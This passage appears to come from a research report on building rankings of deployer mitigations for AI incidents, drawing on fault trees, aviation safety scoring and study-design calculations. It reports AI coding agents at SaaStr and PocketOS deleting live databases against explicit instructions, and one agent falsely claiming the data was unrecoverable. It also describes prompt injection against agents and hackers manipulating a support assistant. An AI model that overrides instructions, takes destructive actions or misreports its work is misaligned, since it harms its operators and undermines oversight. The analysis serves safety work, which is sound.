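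A person would still need to check the suggestions. In spot checks of an early version of the AI Incident Tracker (Mylius 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*), about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Causes are probably harder to judge than severity, because articles describe the harm more often than the safeguards.

### A fault tree for a wrong refund rule

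Engineers often analyse failures with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the smaller events behind it. The diagram shows which events can cause the failure alone and which do so only in combination. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 for a missile launch system, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which also covers its use for AI.

A simple tree for the Air Canada case has three events, all of which had to happen for the passenger to lose money:

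1. The chatbot gives a wrong refund rule, either because its policy text is out of date or because it invents an answer.
2. The passenger doesn't learn the correct rule before travelling.
3. The airline refuses the refund.

Preventing any one of them would have prevented the loss. An analyst can see this without knowing how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never disclosed. The analyst would need that information only to tell which of the two possible causes produced the wrong answer.

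A deployer could use numbers to compare mitigations. Suppose outdated text causes a wrong answer to 1.5% of questions about bereavement fares, and the chatbot invents a rule in another 0.5%. Half of the passengers who get a wrong answer don't learn the correct rule in time, and the airline refuses 90% of their claims. If these events are independent, the chance of a loss is 2% × 50% × 90%, or 0.9% per question.

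| Change | Chance of a loss per question |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90% |
| Keep the policy text up to date | 0.23% |
| Explain the rule at booking, so that only 10% of passengers miss it | 0.18% |
| Honour most of the chatbot's promises, refusing only 10% of claims | 0.10% |

The numbers are invented, but an airline could estimate its own from a sample of chats, a short customer survey and its refund records. In this example, the best protection for passengers is a change in refund policy, which may not appear on any list of AI mitigations. The change also moves the cost to the airline, which would still have a reason to correct the chatbot.

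The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* notes that fault trees become complex for large systems and can hardly represent time. Timing mattered in Moffatt's case because learning the correct rule after the flight was too late. Multiplying the events' probabilities can also mislead. If confusing website wording causes both the chatbot's mistake and the passenger's misunderstanding, the two will occur together more often than the calculation assumes.

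Another difficulty arises when an incident has two sufficient causes. Suppose a chatbot's policy text is out of date, but the chatbot would have invented the same wrong rule without it. Correcting the text and stopping the invention would together have prevented the wrong answer, but neither would have done so alone. An analyst who tests one mitigation at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither has any value.

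Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which defines what caused a particular event, can deal with such cases. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the theory to fault trees. Engineers normally use fault trees to work out what could go wrong, but the paper uses them to explain why something did go wrong. It shows how to derive actual causes from minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to produce the failure. The paper doesn't discuss AI incidents, but an analyst could use the same idea to judge mitigations in combination.

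### Testing whether a measure works

The MIT scan, the expert survey and the study of responses all leave the measurement of effectiveness to later research. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest linking each response to what happened next, such as whether similar incidents recurred, how long the harm lasted and how quickly the organisation recovered. This would clearly improve on counting responses, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any response look successful.

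Suppose 1,000 deployers each average one incident a year, with the exact number varying by chance. In a typical year, about 80 of them have three or more, averaging 3.3. If those 80 all adopt a useless measure, their incidents will still fall by 70% the following year, to an average of one each, because their bad year was mostly bad luck. A better study would compare them with deployers that had an equally bad year and didn't adopt the measure.

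Tests of AI systems provide more direct evidence, but they usually measure wrong answers rather than incidents. A common way to reduce invented answers is to have the system look up real documents first. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* cites research in which general-purpose models gave false information in 58% to 88% of answers about US court cases. Specialist legal research tools from two major publishers did so in more than 17% of queries. These figures come from separate studies with different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of looking things up, though the specialist tools may well be more accurate.

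A more accurate tool could lead to more incidents if people trust it too much. If a tool is wrong 58% of the time but lawyers catch 90% of its errors, 5.8% of its answers will be wrong and go uncorrected. If a better tool is wrong 17% of the time and lawyers catch only half of its errors, the figure rises to 8.5%. A law firm would have to count the errors left in its finished documents to find out whether the new tool had helped.

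## Are AI incidents enough like network intrusions for the method to carry over?

AI incidents are too varied for a single ranking like the Australian one, but those in some kinds of deployment resemble network intrusions fairly closely. The best match is an AI agent that works inside a company's own software, because the deployer decides what the agent can access. Deepfake scams are a much worse match, because the scammer may be the only one using the AI.

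### Five conditions behind the cyber rankings

The Australian agency could write one list for everyone partly because most office networks have email, browsers, passwords and administrator accounts. AI deployments have much less in common. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) discusses systems that schedule baristas' shifts, listen for gunshots and set the home-care hours of disabled people. A chatbot mitigation, such as quoting only the current policy page, would help with none of these.

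Even among generative systems, the typical problem depends on the product. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found that invented answers were common in systems that produce text, but malicious use was the most common problem in systems that produce anything else. Ranking mitigations separately for each class of deployment would largely solve this, because customer-service chatbots, for example, do much the same job at different companies.

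Cyber attackers reuse techniques, which is why four controls could cover so many of the intrusions in the Australian files. Attackers target AI agents too, but Kumar and colleagues found no attacker in 87 of the 184 Agent Incident Registry records with actual harm. Their employer sells agent-security products, so they had no obvious commercial reason to play down attacks.

Accidents can repeat as well. In Li and colleagues' data, all but one of the cases where invented answers harmed people's civil rights involved false information presented in court. Ranking mitigations is in one way easier for accidents than for attacks, because a chatbot that invents refund rules won't look for a way around a new safeguard. A mitigation's coverage of past accidents may therefore predict future protection better than its coverage of past attacks, as long as the system and its users don't change much.

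Intrusions also tend to follow the same three stages, so an analyst can see which controls block the same stage. AI harms have no common sequence, and in some of Hoffmann's cases nothing malfunctions. Attacks on AI agents come closer to having one. Typically, hidden text reaches the agent, the agent follows it, and a tool carries out the harmful action. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of their 487 records to the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a security non-profit's list of the main risks of AI agents. The list gives analysts shared names for what went wrong, but not an order of events.

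Names for mitigations are less settled. "Human review" can mean that a person approves every case or only monitors the system and can step in. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different levels of autonomy. Its coding rules don't count an automatic threshold or a check by the person who was harmed as review. A ranking could adopt these definitions. Security measures are harder to define because, as Hoffmann notes, a defence against one attack on an AI model often fails against similar attacks. Two companies could both report a filter against malicious instructions and have very different protection.

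The last condition is an agency that investigates many cases itself. Driver assistance meets it in the United States, where the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has examined many crashes. In many of them, according to Hoffmann, the system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Such details matter when choosing a mitigation, because even a well-trained driver can do little in under a second.

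In Europe, providers of most high-risk AI systems investigate their own serious incidents. Some companies are also setting up AI incident teams, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that the staff often come from security incident response. They may bring useful methods, but outsiders will learn little if companies don't share their findings.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

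A shortlist for deployers should be based on incidents that a deployer could have prevented and had reason to prevent. Hoffmann divides AI harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The last column below is a judgement that draws partly on the remedies Hoffmann discusses.

| Mechanism | Example | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: someone builds a system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images | Lawmakers, by banning such systems |
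| Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harm | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices for hateful messages | Mainly the developer |
| Attack on an AI system | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards | The developer, and the deployer if there is a separate one |
| AI failure: an error, malfunction or bias | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours | The developer and the deployer |
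| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers accepted faulty accusations of cheating | Mainly the deployer |
| Integration harm: a working system does harm in its setting | Scheduling software gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours | Mainly the deployer |

The cheating case shows why a record of human review needs detail. ETS, which ran an English test for people seeking British visas, used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. Two employees had to agree before ETS invalidated a result. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, and the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas. If a database recorded only that two people reviewed each result, the deployment would look carefully supervised.

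The share of incidents in each group is only partly known. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 (about 45%) to AI failures. In 48 cases (24%), the reports pointed to either harm by design or misuse, but didn't include enough detail about the system to tell which. An incident can count toward more than one share, because several mechanisms can contribute to it.

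In other counts, around four in ten incidents involve malicious use. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases and classified 43% of 9,001 incidents as malicious use. Li and colleagues found it in 198 of 499 incidents, or 40%. An AI Incident Database page on intent lists 416 of 988 incidents as intentional, or 42%. The MIT tracker's figure is higher, at 51%, perhaps because it includes more recent incidents; the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the intentional share has been rising. The four counts draw on many of the same incidents, so they support each other less than independent counts would.

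None of these figures shows how many incidents a deployer could have prevented. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases. Those 1,706 cases are 19% of all incidents, and a shortlist for deployers would do little to prevent most of them. The other 81% include many incidents that only a developer could have prevented, so deployers could have prevented far fewer than 81%.

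A company that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive didn't deploy the AI either. It could have required a second approval for large payments, but that fraud control works just as well against scams that don't use AI. The control could go on a separate list for potential victims.

Blame is also a poor guide to who could have acted. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) attributes an incident to developers if the AI showed a trait that the developers designed deliberately but workers did not want. By this rule, developers may be responsible in 293 of 378 instances. But an employer might have been able to choose a different tool or check its output, so many of the 293 could be used to rank mitigations for deployers.

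A deployer that can prevent harm doesn't always have a reason to do so. Most incidents in Li and colleagues' data harmed people who had not chosen to use the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) similarly notes that children may appear in synthetic images without having an account. A ranking that measured harm only by deployers' losses would favour mitigations that protect paying customers over those that protect non-users.

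### Systems that change without the deployer

A product may have changed by the time its failures reach a database. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of them. A ranking of particular models could therefore be out of date when it is published. Cyber insurers' figures on particular VPN products had the same weakness, although the broader advice to reduce exposed remote access held up from year to year.

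An AI ranking should therefore compare broad functions, such as limiting permissions, instead of products. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. A separate identity check before changing an email address would probably have stopped the hackers, whichever model the assistant used. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar problem with incident categories, which can become outdated. If analysts used a list of technologies drawn up before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, most incidents would now count as "other".

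Even a broad function, such as limiting permissions, needs a minimum standard. An agent that can read every file but delete none has limited permissions, and so does one that can open only one folder. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a possible cause of incidents, and describe an agent that made a computer unusable after its user gave it remote access. But the Agent Incident Registry, the most detailed public source on agents, has no usable information on tool access for any of its 487 records.

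Developers can also change a system while people are using it. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers can make changes without notifying deployers, so a company's chatbot may start to fail even though the company has changed nothing.

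Model updates can also make a mitigation look better than it is. Suppose 4% of deployments have an incident each year. Half of the deployers then add human review, which cuts their risk by a quarter, and at the same time the developer releases an update that halves everyone's risk. The rate among deployers with review falls from 4% to 1.5%, so review appears to cut risk by 62.5% in a before-and-after comparison. The rate among deployers without review falls to 2%, and comparing the two groups over the same period gives the correct figure of 25%. An analyst therefore needs to know which version of the model each deployer was using, and when.

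### Harms that nobody notices

People harmed by AI may not know it, whereas ransomware victims usually know they have been attacked. The Arkansas algorithm made errors for more than 19% of people in the home-care programme. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the mistake until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Some harms show up only in statistics. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. An evaluation eight years later found that the system had led to about 70 dispatches a day and that officers were reaching 911 callers more slowly. A single late arrival wouldn't look like an AI incident. Hoffmann also mentions harms that rarely happen as separate events, namely harm to education from overreliance on AI and harm to relationships from AI companions.

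A deployer can look for hidden errors by checking a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has complained about. It can also monitor totals. A 97% flag rate should have been an obvious warning that ETS's software was unreliable, even though no single flagged recording would have shown this. For harms that build up slowly, researchers can compare outcomes such as emergency response times between places with and without the system. These methods can show whether a mitigation helps even when there are no incidents to count.

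### Disasters that haven't happened yet

A severe event that has never occurred can't contribute to a ranking based on past incidents. Suppose 10,000 deployments run for a year without a disaster. The yearly risk per deployment could still be as high as about 0.03% (the upper 95% limit, 3 ÷ 10,000). At that rate, a million deployments would have about 300 disasters a year. We also can't tell from the clean record which safeguards help, because no disasters occurred with or without them.

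Near misses add cases and show when a mitigation worked. Sidhu and colleagues report that other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but that no such system is widely used for AI. Near misses help only if they have the same causes as the disasters. For example, a reviewer who reliably catches wrong refund rules may still miss an unusual and much more dangerous request.

Testers can create the dangerous situation on purpose, but their tests may cover the wrong failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's reply. None covers accidents without an attacker, which account for nearly half of the harmful records in the registry. Testers could cover these accidents by giving an agent an ordinary task and varying its workload or permissions. Even without a denominator, testers can use incident records to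 find the kinds of failure they have left out.

### Where the analogy is strongest and weakest

The classes of deployment below run roughly from the best fit to the worst for a shortlist aimed at deployers:

| Class | What resembles the cyber case | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with access to company software | Attackers reuse methods, and the deployer can limit permissions | Public records say almost nothing about permissions |
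| Customer-service chatbots | Companies use them for similar tasks and can check the answers | Most failures have no attacker and cause small losses |
| Automated decisions about people | A clear deployer can add checks and appeals | Errors can stay hidden for years |
| Driver assistance | A regulator investigates many crashes | The manufacturer controls most of the mitigations |
| Deepfake scams and abuse | Offenders reuse methods | The person using the AI wants to do harm |
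| AI companions and AI in education | Many people use similar products | Harm builds up slowly, without a distinct incident |

Even for agents, there are few cases. The registry has 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, and 81 of them involve actual harm. Of these, 44 describe real attacks and 34 describe failures without an attacker. These are enough to find recurring problems, but dividing them among a dozen mitigations would leave only a handful for each.

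## How could a ranking of deployer mitigations be built from existing records?

A few incidents can support a rough ranking if analysts read each one closely and publish every judgement. American aviation began this way in the late 1990s, when a team worked from only ten accident reports. The team's scoring method could be applied to AI incidents with few changes.

### How American aviation scored 192 proposals

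Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. Robert Matthews, an analyst at the aviation regulator who had taken part in the team's work, described its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

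The team gave each type of accident to two groups. An analysis group wrote out the chain of events in each accident, identified what had gone wrong, proposed measures against each problem, and rated how effective they would be. An implementation group then judged whether the measures were feasible, considering technology, money, daily operations, timing, regulation and public acceptance.

For accidents during approach and landing, the analysis group came up with 192 measures. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) explains how the implementation group set priorities:

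Priority score = effectiveness (0 to 6) × feasibility (1 to 3)

The group sorted the measures into 20 projects and gave high priority to the 13 that had a measure scoring 5.1 or more. This rule passes a modest measure that is easy to introduce (2 × 3 = 6) but not a powerful one that is very hard to introduce (5 × 1 = 5). The group chose the cutoff after seeing the scores, which makes it easier to favour a project someone already likes, so people ranking AI mitigations should choose theirs beforehand.

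Later, a permanent measurement team weighted each accident by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced its risk. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) expresses the combined severity of 65 accidents as 13.9 "full planeload equivalents". An accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload.

The measurement team also compared costs. According to AeroSafety World, the approved plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. The team left out many other proposals because they would have added little safety at great cost.

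### Did the aviation plan work?

By 2007 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team reported that the fatality rate had fallen by 83%, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*. The measurement team estimated that risk had fallen by 73%, but this is a coverage figure, based on the team's judgements about what each project would have done in past accidents and adjusted for how far each project had been carried out.

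The 83% fall is a real outcome, but it doesn't show which projects worked or how much of the fall they caused. The team formed after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft and changing their procedures for other reasons.

*Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, concluded that fatal accidents are too rare to measure the effect of a single intervention. Commercial aviation had averaged six a year in 1994–96. GAO recommended more sensitive indicators, but of the five teams that had begun introducing safety measures, only one had developed such an indicator.

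Turbulence had killed only four people in 50 years but had injured many more, so the safety team could track turbulence accidents per million flight hours as an indicator. AeroSafety World reported that the turbulence projects seemed to have reduced these accidents. A deployer could similarly count wrong answers or attempted deletions instead of waiting for lawsuits and outages.

### A procedure for AI incidents

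A version of the aviation method for AI deployers could have seven steps:

1. Choose one class of deployment and write down which incidents count.
2. Merge reports of the same event.
3. Record the cause, the safeguards in place and the quality of the evidence.
4. Have two people judge separately whether each candidate mitigation would have prevented the harm, limited it or made no difference.
5. Weight the incidents by severity.
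6. Find the best combination of mitigations, and then consider cost.
7. Change the doubtful judgements and report the range of ranks that results.

The class should reflect the system's purpose. Kornilova and colleagues note that organisations often keep details of their AI systems confidential, so a plain statement of purpose may be all that an analyst can get. To check whether a class is too narrow, Mengesha and colleagues suggest looking at near matches and widening the class if many incidents almost fit the question but few fit it exactly.

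To be included, an incident needs evidence that someone else can check. Kumar and colleagues set aside 52 leads for the Agent Incident Registry because they could not retrieve a supporting source. To find duplicates, they compared identifiers, sources, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match.

The entry for each safeguard should show whether it worked, failed, existed only on paper or was absent, with "unknown" as a separate answer.

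### Four recent failures

Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have unusually good public evidence about safeguards. Three involve coding agents and one a consultant's report.

In July 2025 SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to leave the code alone. The agent was working directly on the live data because the app's test and live versions shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

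The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Under Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the false statement would be a cognitive error with a contextual cause, because the agent had no access to Replit's recovery instructions. Replit then separated test and live databases automatically, which SaaStr believes would have prevented the deletion.

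In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud business went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had reportedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says this could happen with any developer tool. The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for such access.

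Amazon's denial affects whether the outage belongs in the file, but it doesn't weaken the case for restricted access, because in both accounts a tool or a user had more access than the task required.

On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, despite written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. The volume held the live database and its backups. *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (Hackread, 2026) adds that the agent used a root token, a kind of password that gives very broad access.

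Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The automated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists "significant data loss". But Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the cloud provider later restored the data, apparently in full. An analyst who relied on the OECD entry would overestimate the permanent harm.

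The remaining case is a A$440,000 report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. Newsday (2025) reports that it contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that don't exist, all apparently generated by AI. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, pointed out the errors, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. In its apology letter, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is strong evidence that Deloitte had a safeguard in its procedures but didn't use it. The letter doesn't describe what the review would have involved.

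### An illustration with ten incidents

Only three of these cases involve coding agents, too few to support a separate ranking. The illustration below therefore uses a wider class of incidents, in which an organisation used generative AI in its own work or service and the AI's output or action harmed someone. This adds six incidents from earlier sections: the Instagram account takeovers, CNET's faulty articles, the Air Canada chatbot, and the court filings in New York, Utah and California. Most of the ten incidents date from 2025 or 2026.

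| Incident | What went wrong | What is known about safeguards | Main evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Agent deleted live data | Instructions failed; recovery worked | Deployer's account | 1 |
| Amazon | Tool reportedly deleted part of a live environment | Access controls misconfigured | Deployer's account and press, which conflict | 1 |
| PocketOS | Agent deleted live data and backups | Instructions failed; backups deleted too | Founder's account in the press | 3 |
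| Instagram | Assistant gave hackers access to accounts | Unknown | Secondary reports | 3 |
| Deloitte | Invented references and quotation | Review not followed | Deployer's letter | 3 |
| CNET | Factual errors in articles | Human editing failed, if it took place | Company's statements | 1 |
| Three court filings | Invented court decisions | Unknown | Court rulings | 1 each |
| Air Canada | Wrong refund rule | Link to the right policy failed | Tribunal decision | 1 |

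An incident has a weight of 3 if it disrupted customers for more than a day, involved a contract worth over $100,000 or gave strangers control of people's accounts. All others have a weight of 1. These thresholds are arbitrary, but a finer scale would need figures that nobody has published. Mengesha and colleagues recommend making no estimate when the plausible range of harm spans more than a factor of 100, so a real ranking could leave such incidents unweighted.

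The candidates are five measures that a deployer could take:

- **Restricted access:** the AI system can't delete live data or change customers' accounts.
- **Second-person review:** someone other than the system's user approves each live change, document or reply, but doesn't have to look up sources.
- **Source check:** someone compares every factual claim with the original source before anyone relies on it.
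- **Separate backups:** the organisation keeps a recent copy that the system can't reach.
- **Written instructions:** the organisation tells the system what it must not do.

Each measure gets an incident's full weight if it would have prevented the harm and half if it would only have limited the harm. Measures that were already in place are scored on what they actually did. A question mark means the judgment is uncertain, and a dash means the measure had no effect.

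| Incident (weight) | Restricted access | Second-person review | Source check | Separate backups | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr (1) | Prevented | Prevented | – | Limited | – |
| Amazon (1) | Prevented | Prevented | – | – | – |
| PocketOS (3) | Prevented | Prevented? | – | Limited | – |
| Instagram (3) | Prevented | Prevented? | – | – | – |
| Deloitte (3) | – | Prevented? | Prevented | – | – |
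| CNET (1) | – | – | Prevented | – | – |
| Three court filings (1 each) | – | – | Prevented | – | – |
| Air Canada (1) | – | Prevented? | Prevented | – | – |
| **Points out of 16** | **8** | **12** | **8** | **2** | **0** |

Second-person review comes first. Restricted access and source checks share second place.

These verdicts come from a single reading of public accounts, so there is no agreement figure to report. A real project would need one that corrects for chance, such as kappa, because the raw share of matching verdicts would overstate agreement. Of the 50 verdicts in the table, 32 are "no effect", 16 "prevented" and 2 "limited". Two coders who used the three answers in these proportions at random would agree 51% of the time. If they agreed on 40 of the 50 verdicts, or 80%, their kappa would be 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.49), or about 0.59. The project should publish both coders' original verdicts,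 the ranking that each set produces, and the version they settle on after discussion.

### What happens when two verdicts change

Two of the doubtful verdicts are easy to dispute. At PocketOS, the agent was working on a test system, so a colleague might have assumed that the storage volume held only test data and approved the deletion. At Deloitte, a reviewer who read the report without looking up the references might have noticed nothing. The table is already based on the assumption that such a reader would have missed the invented cases in the court filings, so judging Deloitte the same way would be more consistent.

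If both verdicts change to "no effect", second-person review loses half its points and falls from first place to third. The last column below shows the ranks each measure can have across all 16 combinations of the four doubtful verdicts.

| Mitigation | Original points (rank) | Points after two changes (rank) | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person review | 12 (1) | 6 (3) | 1–3 |
| Restricted access | 8 (2, tied) | 8 (1, tied) | 1–2 |
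| Source check | 8 (2, tied) | 8 (1, tied) | 1–2 |
| Separate backups | 2 (4) | 2 (4) | 3–4 |
| Written instructions | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 5 |

The choice of incidents affects the ranking as much as the verdicts do. Removing two of the three court filings would lower source checks to 6 points. Adding ten similar filings to the original three would raise them to 18 points and put them first regardless of the doubtful verdicts. Leaving out the Amazon outage, because the company denies that AI caused it, would put restricted access one point behind source checks.

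The best pair of measures depends less on the doubtful verdicts than the ranking does. Restricted access and source checks are the most reliable pair because together they cover all 16 points whichever way those verdicts go. Second-person review, which originally ranked first, also covers all 16 when paired with source checks, but that total falls to 13 if the PocketOS verdict changes.

Even the perfect score is suspect, because the candidate measures were chosen with these incidents in mind. Four of the incidents involve harmful actions and six involve false statements, and the pair of measures includes one remedy for each type. A real project should take its candidates from an existing list, such as the MIT collection, before anyone reads the incidents. It could then choose a package of measures using half the incidents and check how many of the other half the package covers.

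Written instructions get no points because the agents ignored them at both SaaStr and PocketOS. This is good evidence that instructions alone can't protect a live database. Instructions may still prevent some incidents, but incident records don't include the cases where an agent obeyed and nothing went wrong.

### Adding cost

A deployer could multiply each score by a feasibility rating from 1 to 3, as the aviation team did. Restricted access might get a 3 because it needs little work once set up. Checking sources takes time for every document, so it might get a 2. Review, in which a second person approves everything, might get a 1. The products are 24 for restricted access, 16 for source checks and 12 for review. Review drops from first place to third, although the verdicts are unchanged.

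The ratings are rough, however, and multiplying them exaggerates small differences. If review got a 2 instead of a 1, its score would double to 24 and it would tie for first. Staff hours are a better measure where a deployer can estimate them. They would also show that the same mitigation can take much more work in some settings than in others. Looking up ten court decisions before filing a brief takes an afternoon at most, but an airline that had to look up the facts behind every chatbot answer might save little staff time compared with having its staff write the answers.

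### From coverage to effectiveness

The most direct way to find out whether a mitigation reduces incidents is to follow two groups of deployers for a year, one with the mitigation and one without it. If the mitigation cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the formula for insurers in an earlier section gives:

n = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 deployers in each group

With groups of this size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. They would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. The calculation assumes that the groups are the same size and otherwise comparable, that incidents at different deployers are independent, that every deployer stays in the study for the full year, and that the researchers learn of every incident.

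The number of deployers needed rises quickly when these assumptions fail. If the researchers hear of only half the incidents, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the study needs about 4,700 deployers per group. If a fifth of the deployers that are supposed to have the mitigation never switch it on, the rate in that group is 1.2%, and the study needs about 3,900 per group.

Ranking two useful mitigations is even harder. If one cuts the risk from 2% to 1% and the other cuts it from 2% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 deployers in each group to detect the difference between them, more than three times as many as they would need to show that the better one works.

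### A study that starts with the incidents

A case-control study needs far fewer participants because it starts with deployers that have already had an incident. Researchers should ask these deployers, and comparison deployers that had no incident, which mitigations they had in place on the day of the incident, so that safeguards added afterwards aren't counted.

Suppose half of the comparison deployers lack a mitigation, and the odds of lacking it are twice as high among the cases. An odds ratio of 2 then means that two-thirds of the cases lack it:

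n = 7.85 × [(1/2 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1/3)] ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 133

The study therefore needs about 133 cases and 133 comparisons for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. This assumes that the comparisons come from the same population as the cases, that both groups answer accurately, and that the researchers analyse the data as two groups rather than as matched pairs.

When incidents are scarcer than deployers willing to serve as comparisons, researchers can recruit several comparisons for each case. With four per case, they need about 80 cases and 320 comparisons. The study must be larger when nearly every deployer has the mitigation. If only 10% of comparison deployers lack it, a study with one comparison per case needs about 280 of each.

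Researchers could collect these numbers for AI, starting with the 81 harmful incidents involving generative agents in the Agent Incident Registry. They would have to ask the deployers about their safeguards, and many companies would refuse. Those that agreed might be unusually careful, and the comparison companies that agreed might be even more careful. The study would then make mitigations look more effective than they are. An insurer or regulator that could require both groups to answer would get a less biased result.

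The 81 incidents also differ greatly from one another. A study of restricted access should include only agents that could have changed something important, and would probably need several years of records.

### Introducing a measure in stages

A large deployer can run its own comparison without waiting for other companies. If 40 of its teams use coding agents, it could introduce second-person review in ten randomly chosen teams each month until all 40 have it. In the second month, 20 teams would have review and 20 would not. Comparing them within the same month removes the effect of any model update that reaches all the teams at once. Because every team eventually gets review, the plan is easier to accept than one that leaves half of them without it.

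Serious incidents would be too rare, so the company should count something more common, such as unwanted changes to live systems, including those that someone reversed. It also has to look equally hard for these changes in both groups, or review will seem to cause the mistakes that reviewers find.

People in the same team share habits, so 50 developers in one team provide less information than 50 in different teams. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people per team and r is how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 50 people per team and a similarity of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so a comparison that would otherwise need 2,300 developers per group needs about 4,600.

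Zwerling, Daltroy and colleagues found in *Design and Conduct of Occupational Injury Intervention Studies* that such randomised trials are rare even for measures against ordinary workplace injuries. AI deployers have an advantage because they can often switch a software safeguard on for some teams and collect the results automatically.

### Recreating an incident safely

A deployer can also recreate an incident on a copy of its systems. For the PocketOS case, testers could give an agent a routine task, make a login fail, and leave a powerful token where the agent can find it. They could run the task thousands of times, half with a written instruction not to delete anything, and count the deletions. If the instruction cut deletions from 2% of runs to 1%, about 2,300 runs with it and 2,300 without it would probably be enough to detect the difference. The yearly comparison needs as many deployers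 as this test needs runs, but a computer could finish the runs in days.

Such a test measures how often the agent fails once the situation arises. To estimate the risk in practice, the deployer also needs to know how often the situation arises. If logins fail in this way in one task out of 500, and the agent then deletes live data 2% of the time, it will delete live data about once every 25,000 tasks. The test is less useful for evaluating restricted access, because an agent without permission to delete the data can't do so in any run unless the restriction has a flaw.

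Researchers could also use tests to settle the two verdicts that changed the order in the illustration. They could show 100 developers a deletion request like the one at PocketOS and count how many reject it, then give reviewers a report with invented references and count how many notice. If 70% of the developers reject the deletion and 40% of the reviewers notice the invented references, second-person review gets 2.1 of the 3 points for PocketOS and 1.2 of the 3 for Deloitte. That brings its total to 9.3 points, narrowly ahead of restricted access and source checks. People who know they are in a test may look harder than usual, so a deployer would learn more by planting a few errors in its reviewers' ordinary work and removing them before anything goes out.
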